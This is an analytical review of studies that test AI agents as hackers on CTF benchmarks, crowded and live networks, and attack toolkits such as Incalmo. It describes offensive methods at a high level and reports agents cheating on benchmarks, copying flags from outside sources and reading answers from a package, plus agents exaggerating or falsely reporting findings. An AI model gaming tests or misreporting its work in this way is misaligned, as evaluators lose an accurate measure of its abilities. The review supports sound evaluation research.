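Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that agents rely partly on surface cues but still solve most of the challenges without those cues. The second claim is much better supported than the first. The researchers kept only the challenges that the model had solved, so every score starts at 1.00 and can only stay the same or fall.

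An agent's score on challenges it has already solved would probably fall on a second run even if the challenges stayed the same. A hypothetical agent always solves 30 of 100 challenges, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 50. On its first run it solves about 40, including ten of the uncertain ones. If it retries the same 40 challenges unaltered, it will solve the reliable 30 and about five of the uncertain ten. Its score on those 40 drops from 1.00 to 0.88, although its ability is the same and it would still solve about 40 of the full 100.

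To control for this, the researchers needed to rerun the same challenges unaltered, but they report no such rerun. They acknowledge that they made only one attempt for each combination of model, prompting style and challenge. The samples are also small. The percentages for NYU CTF Bench are consistent with 16 challenges for Codex and 20 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's drop to 0.70 amounts to six challenges.

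Chance affects some models' results much more than others'. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against an unchanged server with three weak services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs, and an outage at Anthropic cut short the other 39. If a researcher took one successful GPT-4o-mini run, renamed something harmless and tried again, the second attempt would fail 44% of the time even if the new name had no effect. These are small or old models, so the figures don't transfer directly to GPT-5, but they show why researchers also need to rerun the unchanged challenge.

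A better-controlled test found almost no effect. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes a system that attacks AI agents through flaws in their software, altered 20 tasks based on real code repositories. The researchers renamed functions, classes and local variables, deleted comments and moved the relevant file. They checked that the known exploit still worked, then ran the original and altered versions of every task three times each, including tasks the system had failed. The success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%.

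| | Solved after the changes | Failed after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 39 | 4 |
| Failed before | 2 | 15 |

A split of four against two could easily be chance. On the same data, Reveree's scoring method, which keeps only the runs that succeeded at first, would show a drop in either direction. The success rate would fall from 1.00 to 0.91 for the 43 runs that succeeded on the original code, and from 1.00 to 0.95 if the comparison started with the 41 successes on the altered code and went back to the original names. Larger reorganisations of the code remain untested.

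The missing control in Reveree therefore makes agents look more brittle than they are. Even so, GPT-5 solved at least 70% of its challenges again after either change. It is unclear whether the new names and descriptions contributed to the losses.

If they did, lost hints could be the reason. One NYU challenge is called "whataxor", which an informed reader would take as a hint to look for XOR, a common operation for scrambling data. An agent that no longer sees this name has lost a legitimate clue, as a person would. The smaller drops on picoCTF are also inconclusive. The models solved most of those challenges before they were altered, so there were probably fewer lucky successes to lose.

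### Remembered flags, solutions and techniques

An agent can also succeed because its model was trained on a solution to the challenge. Public solutions to CTF challenges, known as write-ups, often contain the flag and every step that leads to it. A model trained on them might have memorized the flag, the steps for that challenge, or only the general technique. The technique would still help on a real target, but the flag would not.

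Benkraouda and colleagues tested for remembered flags by giving models a challenge's description without any files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). For 25.9% of the flags, it produced at least four consecutive characters. GPT-5 and Codex had no exact matches but reached 25.9% and 18.5% on this looser measure. A four-character match is weak evidence of memory, since flags often contain words that a model could guess from the description. On NYU CTF Bench, no model reproduced a full flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%. New names and descriptions appeared to reduce performance most on this benchmark, so remembered flags are a poor explanation for those drops.

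Memorized flags don't explain much of Evolve-CTF's results either. Its transformations change only the code, so an agent that recalled the flag after reading the task description could have submitted it for every version. The low success rate after obfuscation suggests that few agents could do this.

A third approach is to tell the model not to use its memory. *CTFusion* added an instruction to the D-CIPHER agent's prompt that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". The agent had three attempts at each of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. With the added instruction, the number of challenges it solved fell from 26 to 17 using GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper suggests that a significant portion of D-CIPHER's success on the benchmark comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

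The fall of 3.9 percentage points could have other explanations. It could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points if the two sets of runs are independent. The instruction is also so broad that a model following it literally would avoid using knowledge it needed, because knowledge of encryption or of how a web server works also comes from pre-training. The instruction might also make the model more cautious, so that it gives up sooner. On the other hand, a model can't reliably identify the source of an idea, so it may have kept using remembered solutions despite the instruction. In that case the experiment would underestimate their effect.

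The same instruction could be tried on challenges written after the models' training ended. The models would have no write-ups to remember, so any drop would have to come from the instruction itself or from chance. CTFusion's live competitions would have been suitable, but the paper reports results with this instruction only for the old benchmark.

The live competitions provide separate evidence of contamination, since EnIGMA and D-CIPHER both did less than half as well on them as on NYU CTF Bench. The researchers compared difficulty using the weights that a website for CTF players assigns to competitions, and found the two sets broadly similar. But these weights apply to whole events, not individual challenges, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of remembered solutions from that of a difference in difficulty.

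An agent that can search the web can look up a challenge's answer, so its benchmark score can rise for reasons unrelated to hacking skill, even if the model's training data don't include the benchmark. CTFusion reports that a search tool almost doubled D-CIPHER's success rate on NYU CTF Bench, to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one run, it installed a Python package published for the benchmark and read the answer from it.

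*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced where each flag came from in 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 public challenges. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, of which 127 first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human experts reviewed all 127 and judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from memory, so directly remembered flags were rare.

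More seriously, the records often contained no evidence of an attack. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of recovered flags followed an exploit that Milner and colleagues could trace. In other cases the flag was visible somewhere in the environment. Counting only flags with a traced exploit lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. This is a weakness of the test environments, since a real network doesn't contain a string that counts as a successful break-in.

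This method can't detect a remembered solution if the agent carries it out, because an agent following a recalled write-up leaves the same kind of record as one that found the steps itself. *ExploitBench* checked its own records for memorization and reports that models recalled general techniques and kinds of flaw, then built an attack from the details of the patch. The paper compares this to how a human exploit researcher works, and doesn't claim to have ruled out memorization in every case.

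### Random ports and file paths in CTF-Dojo

Changes to a machine's settings are closer to what an agent would find on an unfamiliar network. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* randomized these settings while collecting successful attempts to use as training data. Before each attempt, the software could assign new port numbers, move files to other directories, add code that does nothing, and change timestamps and installed packages. It also generated new flags where the challenge allowed it. Each challenge's weakness and core logic stayed the same.

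Two models attempted the challenges up to four times each, and the researchers counted how many different challenges each model solved at least once.

| Model | Same settings every time | New settings every time | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 169 | 211 | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 156 | 217 | 39.1% |

Contrary to the paper, these results don't confirm that varied settings prevent "brittle overfitting to environment artifacts". Nobody trained either model between attempts, and a model that starts each attempt afresh can't overfit to settings from the previous one. If the models had already depended on standard ports and paths, changing these should have lowered their scores, but the scores rose.

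The paper mentions a simpler cause. A language model wrote the configuration of each challenge, and some configurations contained mistakes. If a mistake makes a challenge unsolvable, all four attempts fail when the settings are fixed, but a later attempt may get a working configuration when the settings change each time. If, for example, a random fifth of all configurations were broken and the agent solved every challenge that worked, it would solve 80 of 100 challenges with fixed settings and nearly all 100 with new settings on each of four attempts, a gain of about 25%.

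That assumption is probably too pessimistic. In the researchers' own checks, 98% of the challenges started properly and responded on the expected port. But a service can respond and still be impossible to exploit, for example because a file is in the wrong place. Varied settings might also lead the model to try different approaches, which would increase the number of challenges it solves at least once. Neither explanation easily accounts for why the varied settings also did better, by a smaller margin, when each model had only one attempt.

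Researchers could test the claim about overfitting by training one model on attempts with fixed settings and another on attempts with varied settings, then comparing them on machines configured in a third way. The paper doesn't include this comparison. Its results do suggest that unusual ports and directories were not a serious obstacle for these two models, but the software changed so many things at once that a benefit from one change could have hidden a small harm from another.

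### New addresses and other releases

Agents that learn one network by trial and error clearly depend on familiar settings. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a simulated company network with 11 machines and changed only the machines' numerical addresses. They trained agents on five sets of addresses and tested them on a sixth. Conventional reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, did much worse with the new addresses because they had tied their actions to particular numbers. Agents based on language models had the highest success rate on the sixth set.

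The language models hadn't trained on this network, so no set of addresses was more familiar to them than the others. The models had other problems, such as repeating actions or choosing invalid ones. The simulation has no command line and offers only five kinds of action, including scanning a network and exploiting a service. It therefore can't show how an agent would cope with real tools after such a change.

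Changing the version of real software is a tougher test. In *CrossPloit*, Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started with 97 working exploits for known flaws in Python web software and tried to make them work on slightly older releases. For 45 of the flaws, they found a total of 149 vulnerable older releases that four major vulnerability databases didn't list as affected. The original exploits worked unchanged on only 22 of these releases, and the other 127 became the benchmark.

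One flaw is in Django, a popular framework for building websites. A long, specially constructed text makes one of its functions so slow that it can tie up the server. Django 4.0 processes the text from the public exploit in a few milliseconds, but the same function has another slow path that a different text triggers. A tester who only reran the public exploit would wrongly conclude that this release is safe. To find the other text, the agent has to read the older code and understand why the original attack worked.

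Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested nine models in two harnesses, giving the agents the working exploit, the description of the flaw, the patch and the older release's source code. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in a general programming harness called OpenHands, adapted 74 of the 127 exploits (58.3%). When the exploit needed a different route to the flaw, as in the Django example, no combination succeeded more than 37.9% of the time. An older kind of tool, which only varies the input and can't rewrite the exploit's code, succeeded 8.7% of the time.

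Brittleness only partly explains these failures, because an exploit that has to take a new route requires more analysis than one that already works. Replaying a memorized exploit unchanged would work on only 22 of the benchmark's 149 releases, or about 15%, while the best agent could raise the total to 96, or 64%. People had already shown that all 149 were exploitable, but an agent facing an arbitrary old release wouldn't know whether it was.

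The example exploit still helped a lot. When the researchers withheld both the exploit and the description of its environment from one combination of model and harness, the success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. An agent that remembers a public exploit may have a similar advantage on a nearby release, even if the exploit no longer works as written.

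## Crowded and live networks with no marked target

CrossPloit's agents at least knew which program had the flaw. A penetration tester often starts with only a range of network addresses, and most of the services that answer there are harmless. Agents usually do worse under such conditions than on single challenges, but the tests that show this tend to change several things at once:

- Noise means that harmless services run alongside the vulnerable one, and the agent has to rule them out.
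- Breadth means that there are more places to look than the agent's budget allows it to examine thoroughly.
- Unfamiliar equipment means devices that the agent can't easily operate or whose replies it misreads.

Breadth and noise are separate problems. Ten websites that each contain a flaw give an agent a lot to search but no harmless targets to rule out. A single machine with one vulnerable service and seven harmless ones is noisy, but there is little to search because one scan lists all eight. A larger budget should help with breadth, and a browser that the agent can operate should help with some gaps in its tools, but neither would do much for an agent that can't tell a harmless service from a vulnerable one.

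### Harmless services on the same machine

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TermiBench, a benchmark that varies how many harmless services run alongside a vulnerable one. Each of its 510 simulated machines has one of 30 known flaws from 2015 to 2025, which affect 25 different services. Thirty machines run only the vulnerable service. The other 480 also run one, three, five or seven harmless services, with 120 machines at each level. The researchers drew the harmless services at random from 14 common ones, such as databases, mail servers and file sharing.

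The agent gets only a range of addresses. To succeed, it must obtain a working shell on the target, which is closer than a flag to what an attacker wants.

Mai and colleagues compared their own agent, TermiAgent, with VulnBot and a version of PentestGPT that runs its own commands. Each agent made five attempts on each of 230 machines. The table shows the share of machines on which each agent obtained a shell at least once.

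| Agent | Model | No harmless services | One | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent | GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| TermiAgent | DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| TermiAgent | Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| VulnBot | Four models combined | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| PentestGPT | Four models combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth model was the smaller Qwen3-8B. The table leaves out its results with TermiAgent because the published figures for the five levels add up to 111 machines, not the stated total of 131.

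Noise had no consistent effect on TermiAgent. It averaged 42% across the three models in the table on machines with no harmless services and 55% on machines with seven. Harmless services are unlikely to help an agent, so the rise probably comes from chance and the choice of machines. The researchers tested all 30 machines without harmless services but only a random 50 of the 120 at each other level, so some levels may have had easier flaws. Attacking the same 30 flaws at every level would have been a stricter test.

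VulnBot obtained 27 shells, 21 of them on machines with at most three harmless services. Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that it can't cope with crowded machines. They may be right, since about 15 of the 27 would have come from those machines if crowding had made no difference. But VulnBot succeeded in only 6 of 120 cases when no harmless services were running, so crowding explains very little of its failure on this benchmark and none of PentestGPT's.

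### Missing hints and overloaded memory

A better explanation is that TermiBench gives agents so little information. Prompts in the older benchmark AutoPenBench can include a username and password, the location of the flag and which tool to start. Mai and colleagues cut these prompts down to a range of addresses and the instruction to get the flag, and left the 33 targets unchanged. With DeepSeek-V3, VulnBot's successes fell from 9 to 3 and TermiAgent's from 15 to 8. With Qwen3-30B, VulnBot's fell from 7 to 2 and TermiAgent's from 15 to 10. Much of the agents' apparent hacking skill in the original results depended on those hints.

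Some of the failures on TermiBench came from gaps in the agents' tooling. In more than half of its attempts, PentestGPT wrote a scanning command with a placeholder for the target's address, which a human operator would have filled in. VulnBot's software couldn't handle GPT-5's commands, which were longer than DeepSeek-V3's and chained several programs together. VulnBot obtained 3 shells with GPT-5, the stronger model, and 15 with DeepSeek-V3.

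TermiAgent has two features that the other agents lack. One is a library of about 2,450 packaged exploits with short manuals. Removing the part of the library that came from public code repositories reduced the number of machines that TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B broke into from 118 to 83. The exploits contain security knowledge, so the drop reflects more than the loss of tooling.

The other feature is a memory arranged as a tree, with branches for each service and each possible way in. The model reads only the branch it is working on. When it was given the whole history instead, successes fell from 118 to 39. The model and the exploits stayed the same, so the drop clearly shows a tooling gap.

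Without the memory, TermiAgent lost the most successes, nearly 20 of 36, on machines with seven harmless services, so Mai and colleagues consider the memory critical on crowded machines. But TermiAgent also had the most successes to lose there, and the share it lost was smaller than elsewhere, a little over half compared with almost three-quarters. An attempt can produce a long, confusing history even on a machine with a single service, for instance when one exploit after another fails.

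### A whole domain instead of one website

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud-security company Wiz, varied how widely agents had to search. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked ten websites modelled on real incidents. Given one website at a time, all three models solved the same nine challenges, usually for less than a dollar per success.

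The testers then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all ten challenges and left them to decide where to look. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. This tests breadth fairly cleanly because the challenges stayed the same. But the agents were still guaranteed something to find, since their instruction was to find all ten flags, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*.

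Wiz Research and Irregular attribute the decline to scattered effort. The agents jumped between parts of the domain, tested for superficial problems and were less likely to pursue a promising lead. The human tester narrowed the search whenever something looked interesting.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two agents are equally good at breaking into websites. Each has 100 turns for ten websites, and needs 10 turns to look over a site and another 40 to break into it. If the first agent looks over every site before attacking any, it will use up its turns and find no flags. If the second starts attacking the third site because a page there looks odd, it will have a flag after 70 turns.

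Even the second agent needs 70 turns to find its flag, and 50 would have been enough if someone had told it the right site. Some of the extra cost in the real test was therefore unavoidable, but it isn't clear how much, because Wiz Research and Irregular don't report a cost or score for their human tester on the whole domain.

The higher cost is better evidence than the missed flags because the cost per success accounts for failed runs in both conditions. For three of the nine challenges, agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs even when they faced each challenge alone. At those rates, one attempt at each of the three would solve all of them only 3% to 22% of the time, so a wide-ranging run could easily miss a flag by chance.

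PACEbench has a similar result. Several models could exploit one known flaw when it was on a machine by itself, but none could when the machine was part of a larger group. Liu and colleagues describe every machine in this type of scenario as having a flaw, which contradicts their explanation that harmless machines in the group caused the failure. The agents instead had more vulnerable machines to cover, with 150 turns for the whole group compared with 80 for the single machine. The result concerns just one flaw, and the best model in the experiment was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

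### An agent that searched too narrowly

In a live investigation, an agent made the opposite mistake. Wiz's monitoring had raised an alert about a customer's server, whose public address showed only an error page. The investigators gave the agent three directories they had found by trying about 60,000 common names. The agent made roughly 500 tool calls in an hour, trying sophisticated attacks on those directories, and achieved nothing.

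A human investigator then tried a list of 350,000 names and found the administration page of a message-queue program (which passes data between applications). The page accepted the default password. This took about five minutes, although watching the agent fail had given the investigator an advantage.

Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that agents can trust their prompt too much. That would explain both results. The agents told to search everywhere spread their effort too widely, and the agent given three directories searched only those. In both cases, the agents kept the same search scope even when the search was going badly. A simple test would be to give an agent only the server's address and see whether it looks for other directories itself.

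An agent might not search thoroughly. One of the ten challenges had a publicly accessible folder named "uploads". Standard tools find such folders by trying long lists of names, but the agents wrote their own scripts with their own lists. When a list didn't include "uploads", the agent missed the folder and moved on to more complicated attacks. Wiz Research and Irregular found that the models needed specific instructions to use specialised software, so better prompting might fix this failure.

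### Unmarked targets and models from 2026

Several members of the TermiBench team also worked on AgentCyberRange, which tests newer models. Its web tasks cover 110 flaws in 15 real applications. Liu and colleagues got the best results with GPT-5.5 in the programming agent Codex. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only an application's address, and 33.0% when given more specific hints. On simulated company networks, which also contain harmless services, the same kind of hints raised its score from 31.7% to 46.3%.

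Hints narrow an agent's search, but they can also include the type of flaw or its CVE number, so they change more than the breadth of the search. Even with hints, the agent failed two-thirds of the web tasks, so trouble finding the right place can't be the whole problem. The agents also found real flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, an image-generation program. A score that counts only listed flaws would miss these.

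Repeated runs are another way to tell whether an agent lacks the skill to find a flaw or looked elsewhere. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of three practice applications, which had 108 known flaws in total. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No agent found all the known flaws in a single run. But the agent Strix, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found nearly twice the share of flaws across its three runs combined as it did in an average single run. It had no memory of earlier runs, so it must have found many flaws in one run that it missed in another. It missed those flaws because of where it happened to look or how far it followed a lead.

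Running an agent repeatedly is therefore a cheap way to widen its coverage if its reports are reliable. Another agent, PentAGI, used the same model but produced so many false reports that merging its runs lowered a combined score that favours accuracy.

One of the three applications came from a CTF-style benchmark with a single flag, and the researchers' experts listed 20 flaws in it. A test scored by that flag would count the application as solved after the first useful flaw. An agent can also use the flag to confirm that it has succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents produce more false reports and exaggerate minor findings when there is no flag.

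### A university network with 8,000 machines

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, moved the test to the live network of a university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnetworks. Most ran Unix-type operating systems, but the network also included internet-connected devices, embedded systems and a few Windows machines. The researchers neither planted flaws nor removed machines. The department's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some activity they would normally block, so the defenses were weaker than those a real intruder would face.

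The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, placed second in a field that included ten professional testers. Its supervising model keeps a task list and starts other agents to follow up leads, at one point running eight at once. ARTEMIS can summarise its progress and start a new session when its context fills up or it treats the task as finished.

This design made almost no difference on CTF challenges. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and the benchmark's own agent solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, again with GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, Codex 38.6 and the Cybench agent 19.4, on a scale that gives more points for difficult and serious findings. The agents differed less in the number of valid findings, with six for ARTEMIS and four for each of the others.

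These figures are rough because each agent had only one run. The gap probably arose because persistence and organisation matter more on a wide network than in a puzzle. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and Cybench's agent after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted towards its score. ARTEMIS could also investigate several leads at once, whereas one of the professionals noticed a poorly secured directory server early on but never went back to it. A tidy benchmark can therefore hide weak tooling as well as limited generalization, because a weak harness may be good enough for short tasks.

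Lin and colleagues also examined four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They ran ARTEMIS with GPT-5 five times on each flaw, with a different amount of help each time and a two-hour limit. It found every flaw at least once and succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials. The researchers conclude that it had the technical skill to exploit these flaws but had trouble recognising them.

The number of machines to search explained only part of that trouble. In one set of trials, the agent learned only which of the 8,000 machines to examine, and it still found at most one of the four flaws. (The paper's text and its table of results disagree about which hints worked for one flaw.) The agent tended to find something minor on the machine, report it and move on. Each flaw had only one trial at each level of help, so the exact numbers mean little, but naming the right machine clearly wasn't enough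 for the agent to find most of the flaws.

### Graphical interfaces and old servers

One of the four flaws involved TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen on a web page and lets the user control its keyboard and mouse. Several on the university network didn't require a password, so anyone who opened the page could operate the connected Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found this flaw, which is obvious to a person who sees a Windows desktop in the browser.

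ARTEMIS worked from the command line and struggled with the graphical page. It searched the web for known flaws in TinyPilot, reported two minor configuration mistakes and overlooked the open desktop. With help, it found that flaw in two of the five trials. The lack of a usable browser made the flaw hard to notice, but the agent could still confirm it. Testing the same model with a working browser would show how much of the problem came from the interface and how much from the agent's habit of moving on after a minor finding.

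The agent also wrongly reported logging in to some systems with default passwords. After each failed login, the server had redirected it to the login page, which loaded with a success code. A person looking at a browser would see the login form again. Software that controls a browser might prevent this mistake, but so would reading the page's text, which the agent could get from the command line.

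Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS exploit an older server. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in an iDRAC server, a component for managing a Dell machine remotely. An older iDRAC server on the network had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the server using a command-line program with certificate checking turned off, and both exploited the flaw.

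The professionals had Kali Linux, so they could have done the same. Whether equipment is an obstacle depends on both the equipment and the tools the tester normally uses. In these examples, people had trouble with old equipment, while the agent had trouble with a graphical page. Neither example shows that a model has a general difficulty with unusual devices.

Benchmarks can easily miss such obstacles. Mai and colleagues excluded exploits that need a person to operate an interface from TermiAgent's library, and they acknowledge that the agent has trouble with complex web applications. Its TermiBench results are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a network full of web-based control panels.

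### AISI's own cloud platform

The university test used models from 2025. AISI tested newer models on a staging copy of its own research platform and published the results in July 2026 as *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy ran separately and contained no real data, but had the same detection systems and defences as the live platform. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, it wasn't built to test agents.

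The simulated attacker had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data or gain more privileges. AISI's staff used three methods over two weeks:

| Method | What the model did | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | Reviewed the code as a security specialist would | The most reports rated high or critical, many of them overstated or not exploitable |
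| Autonomous testing | Tried to reach forbidden data in the running system | A working five-step attack |
| Testing with a human expert | Proposed actions that a security researcher approved, while the researcher pursued the best leads | The same underlying weakness |

The five-step attack let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150. This is good evidence that a current agent can succeed on a real platform with no planted flaw and no flag, at least if it starts with an account and a clear goal.

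The study can't show how reliably agents do this, because AISI doesn't report how many attempts each model made or how many failed. The study also lacks a simpler version of the platform for comparison, so the separate effects of noise, breadth and unfamiliar technology are unknown. The defences didn't prevent the attack. A basic commercial alert system reported nothing, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other credentials, which might have exposed an agent on a network where somebody was ready to respond.

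The false alarms came mainly from reading source code. Some of the reported flaws were deliberate compromises by the engineers. Others were harmless because another part of the code, which the model hadn't checked, already guarded against them. AISI doesn't say how many reports were wrong, but sorting them took so much of its most experienced engineers' time that reading source code, the easiest method to start, became the most labour-intensive. A model that can only read code can't try an attack and see it fail. In that respect, it was easier to be accurate on the running system, although the work there was harder.

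Other parts of the British government had a similar experience with public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine organisations used models to find 407 possible weaknesses. Some were serious and previously unknown, and other safeguards already covered some of the rest. One team had several agents check each finding in turn, though a person still checked every line. One of the agents lowered a weakness's rating after finding a backup mechanism.

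## Incalmo and other toolkits that replace the raw command line

ARTEMIS organised its work on the university network better than the other agents, but its models still had to write their own commands. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that takes over most of that work. The model states an intention, such as scanning a network, and ordinary software turns it into commands. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, found that with this toolkit, models that had almost completely failed on simulated company networks could break into most of them.

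### What the toolkit takes over

Incalmo offers the model five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. The model writes a short Python function that calls one or more of them. The function can contain a loop, so the model can ask the toolkit to break into every database server it has found. A separate program for each task then chooses the commands and runs them. In the standard version, none of these programs uses a language model.

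Three services support the tasks. One stores their results in a database of machines and services, another works out possible routes of attack, and the third maintains a connection to each machine the attacker controls.

| Part of the work | With only a shell | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The model writes each command and its options | The task program writes them |
| Sessions | The model keeps logins and connections open | A service maintains them |
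| Output | The model reads whatever the command prints | Software extracts the facts, and the model queries them |
| Routes | The model works out which machine can reach which | A service lists the possible routes |
| Exploits | The model finds or writes one and runs it | The task program picks one from a library and runs it |
| Overall plan | The model decides | The model decides |

EnIGMA's tools were much narrower, since the model still had to decide what to type into each session.

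One of the simulated networks copies the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The original attackers used a publicly known flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, then found passwords on a web server and took data from 48 databases. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 attacked the copy as follows:

1. It asked for a scan of the outside network, which found two vulnerable web servers.
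2. It asked the toolkit to take over one of them, which turned out to be a dead end.
3. It took over the other and asked for a search of its files. The search found login details for the databases.
4. It asked the toolkit to take over all the databases.
5. It asked for their data. The toolkit worked out that the files had to go through a web server to reach the attacker.

The model chose the order of these steps and abandoned the first server when it proved useless. It never had to specify the flaw in Struts or how to exploit it.

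### Results on ten networks and then forty

In June 2025, Anthropic summarised a first round of tests in which six models attacked ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 had any success, taking a single file from one network. The totals combine all six models, so no single model necessarily did this well.

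The current version of the paper extends the benchmark to 40 networks. Singer and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 five attempts at each network with Incalmo, and five with only a shell and a prompt they had written with a security expert. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and 3 with the shell. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

This measure is lenient because a network counts as a success if the agent reaches at least one of its targets in at least one of the five attempts. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, but it reached every target on only nine, even with the five attempts combined.

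The choice of model mattered little with Incalmo. Singer and colleagues tested it with ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks. On the Equifax network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took data from dozens of databases, while the larger Sonnet 4, using the shell, took a single file.

### A better interface or part of the task

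These failures disappeared when the tools changed and the model stayed the same, which fits the definition of a tooling gap. But Incalmo also supplies exploits and information about where people tend to leave passwords, so it does part of the task itself. Singer and colleagues tested several variants that help separate the effect of better tools from the effect of Incalmo doing part of the task.

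| Variant | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full toolkit | 10 | Each of ten models succeeded on 6 to 9 |
| The model can't query the stored results or routes | 10 | 1 to 5 fewer successes |
| 19 small ready-made actions replace the five tasks | 10 | No successes with any of ten models |
| Sonnet 3.5 carries out all five tasks itself | 3 | No successes |
| Sonnet 3.5 carries out only the moves to other machines | 3 | Success on all 3 |

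The 19 small actions included reading a file and running a ready-made Struts exploit, so the model didn't have to write commands or exploits. It could also still query the stored results and routes. It failed anyway, so correct syntax and finished exploits can't explain Incalmo's success by themselves. The five tasks also contain security knowledge that a human tester has to learn, such as which folders to search for passwords and how to match an exploit to a machine.

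However, the variant with 19 actions may have been unusually awkward to use, because the model couldn't do anything outside the list. Models with an unrestricted shell did slightly better, partially succeeding on two of the same ten networks.

The variants in which Sonnet 3.5 carried out tasks itself suggest that exploitation wasn't the main obstacle. Moving to another machine often requires an exploit, and Sonnet 3.5 managed to move on all three networks when the toolkit handled the other tasks. It failed when it had to do everything. Small weaknesses can add up to this kind of failure. An agent that completed each of five steps 70% of the time would complete all five only 17% of the time. Singer and colleagues also limited the model to ten exchanges per task, which may have been too few for some tasks.

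The shell-only agent's records also suggest that syntax was not its biggest problem. On the two networks where it did best, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. It used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. The share of irrelevant commands probably overstates the problem, because the researchers judged relevance against solutions written by people who already knew the network. For example, they counted password guessing as irrelevant, but an agent can't know beforehand that it won't work.

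Long output also caused trouble. In one attempt, the agent ran 108 commands, one of which printed more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Storing results in a database is a fair remedy because it gives the model no guidance on how to attack anything. The variant that removed the model's access to the database also removed its access to the list of routes, so the experiment can't show how much the database helped.

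It is also unclear how much the model contributes. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it made little progress, so a large library of actions is not enough. But Caldera's tools differ from Incalmo's. A better control would be a short script that uses Incalmo's five tasks to scan every network, attack every machine it can reach and copy whatever it finds. If the script succeeded on most of the networks, the toolkit would account for nearly all of Incalmo's success. This is plausible, given how little the choice of model mattered.

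Some failures remained even with the full toolkit. The three networks where Sonnet 4 failed required one scan from outside and another from a machine inside. The model didn't seem to account for how scan results can depend on where the scan is run. It also sometimes stopped after reaching one target, although the toolkit could have listed routes to others. Singer and colleagues think a better route service could fix the scanning problem, but that would move even more of the planning from the model to the toolkit.

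### Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax network

Anthropic later compared three attempts at the Equifax simulation step by step. The shell-only attempts ran on Kali Linux.

| Step | Sonnet 3.5, only a shell | Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, only a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the targets | Searched its own machine and gave up | Requested a scan, which took seconds | Scanned the network in about two minutes |
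| Identify the flaw | Not reached | The toolkit did it | Recognised a Struts sample application and remembered the flaw |
| Exploit it | Not reached | The toolkit did it | Wrote the exploit itself |
| Take the data | Not reached | Took data from 48 databases | Took at least two database files |

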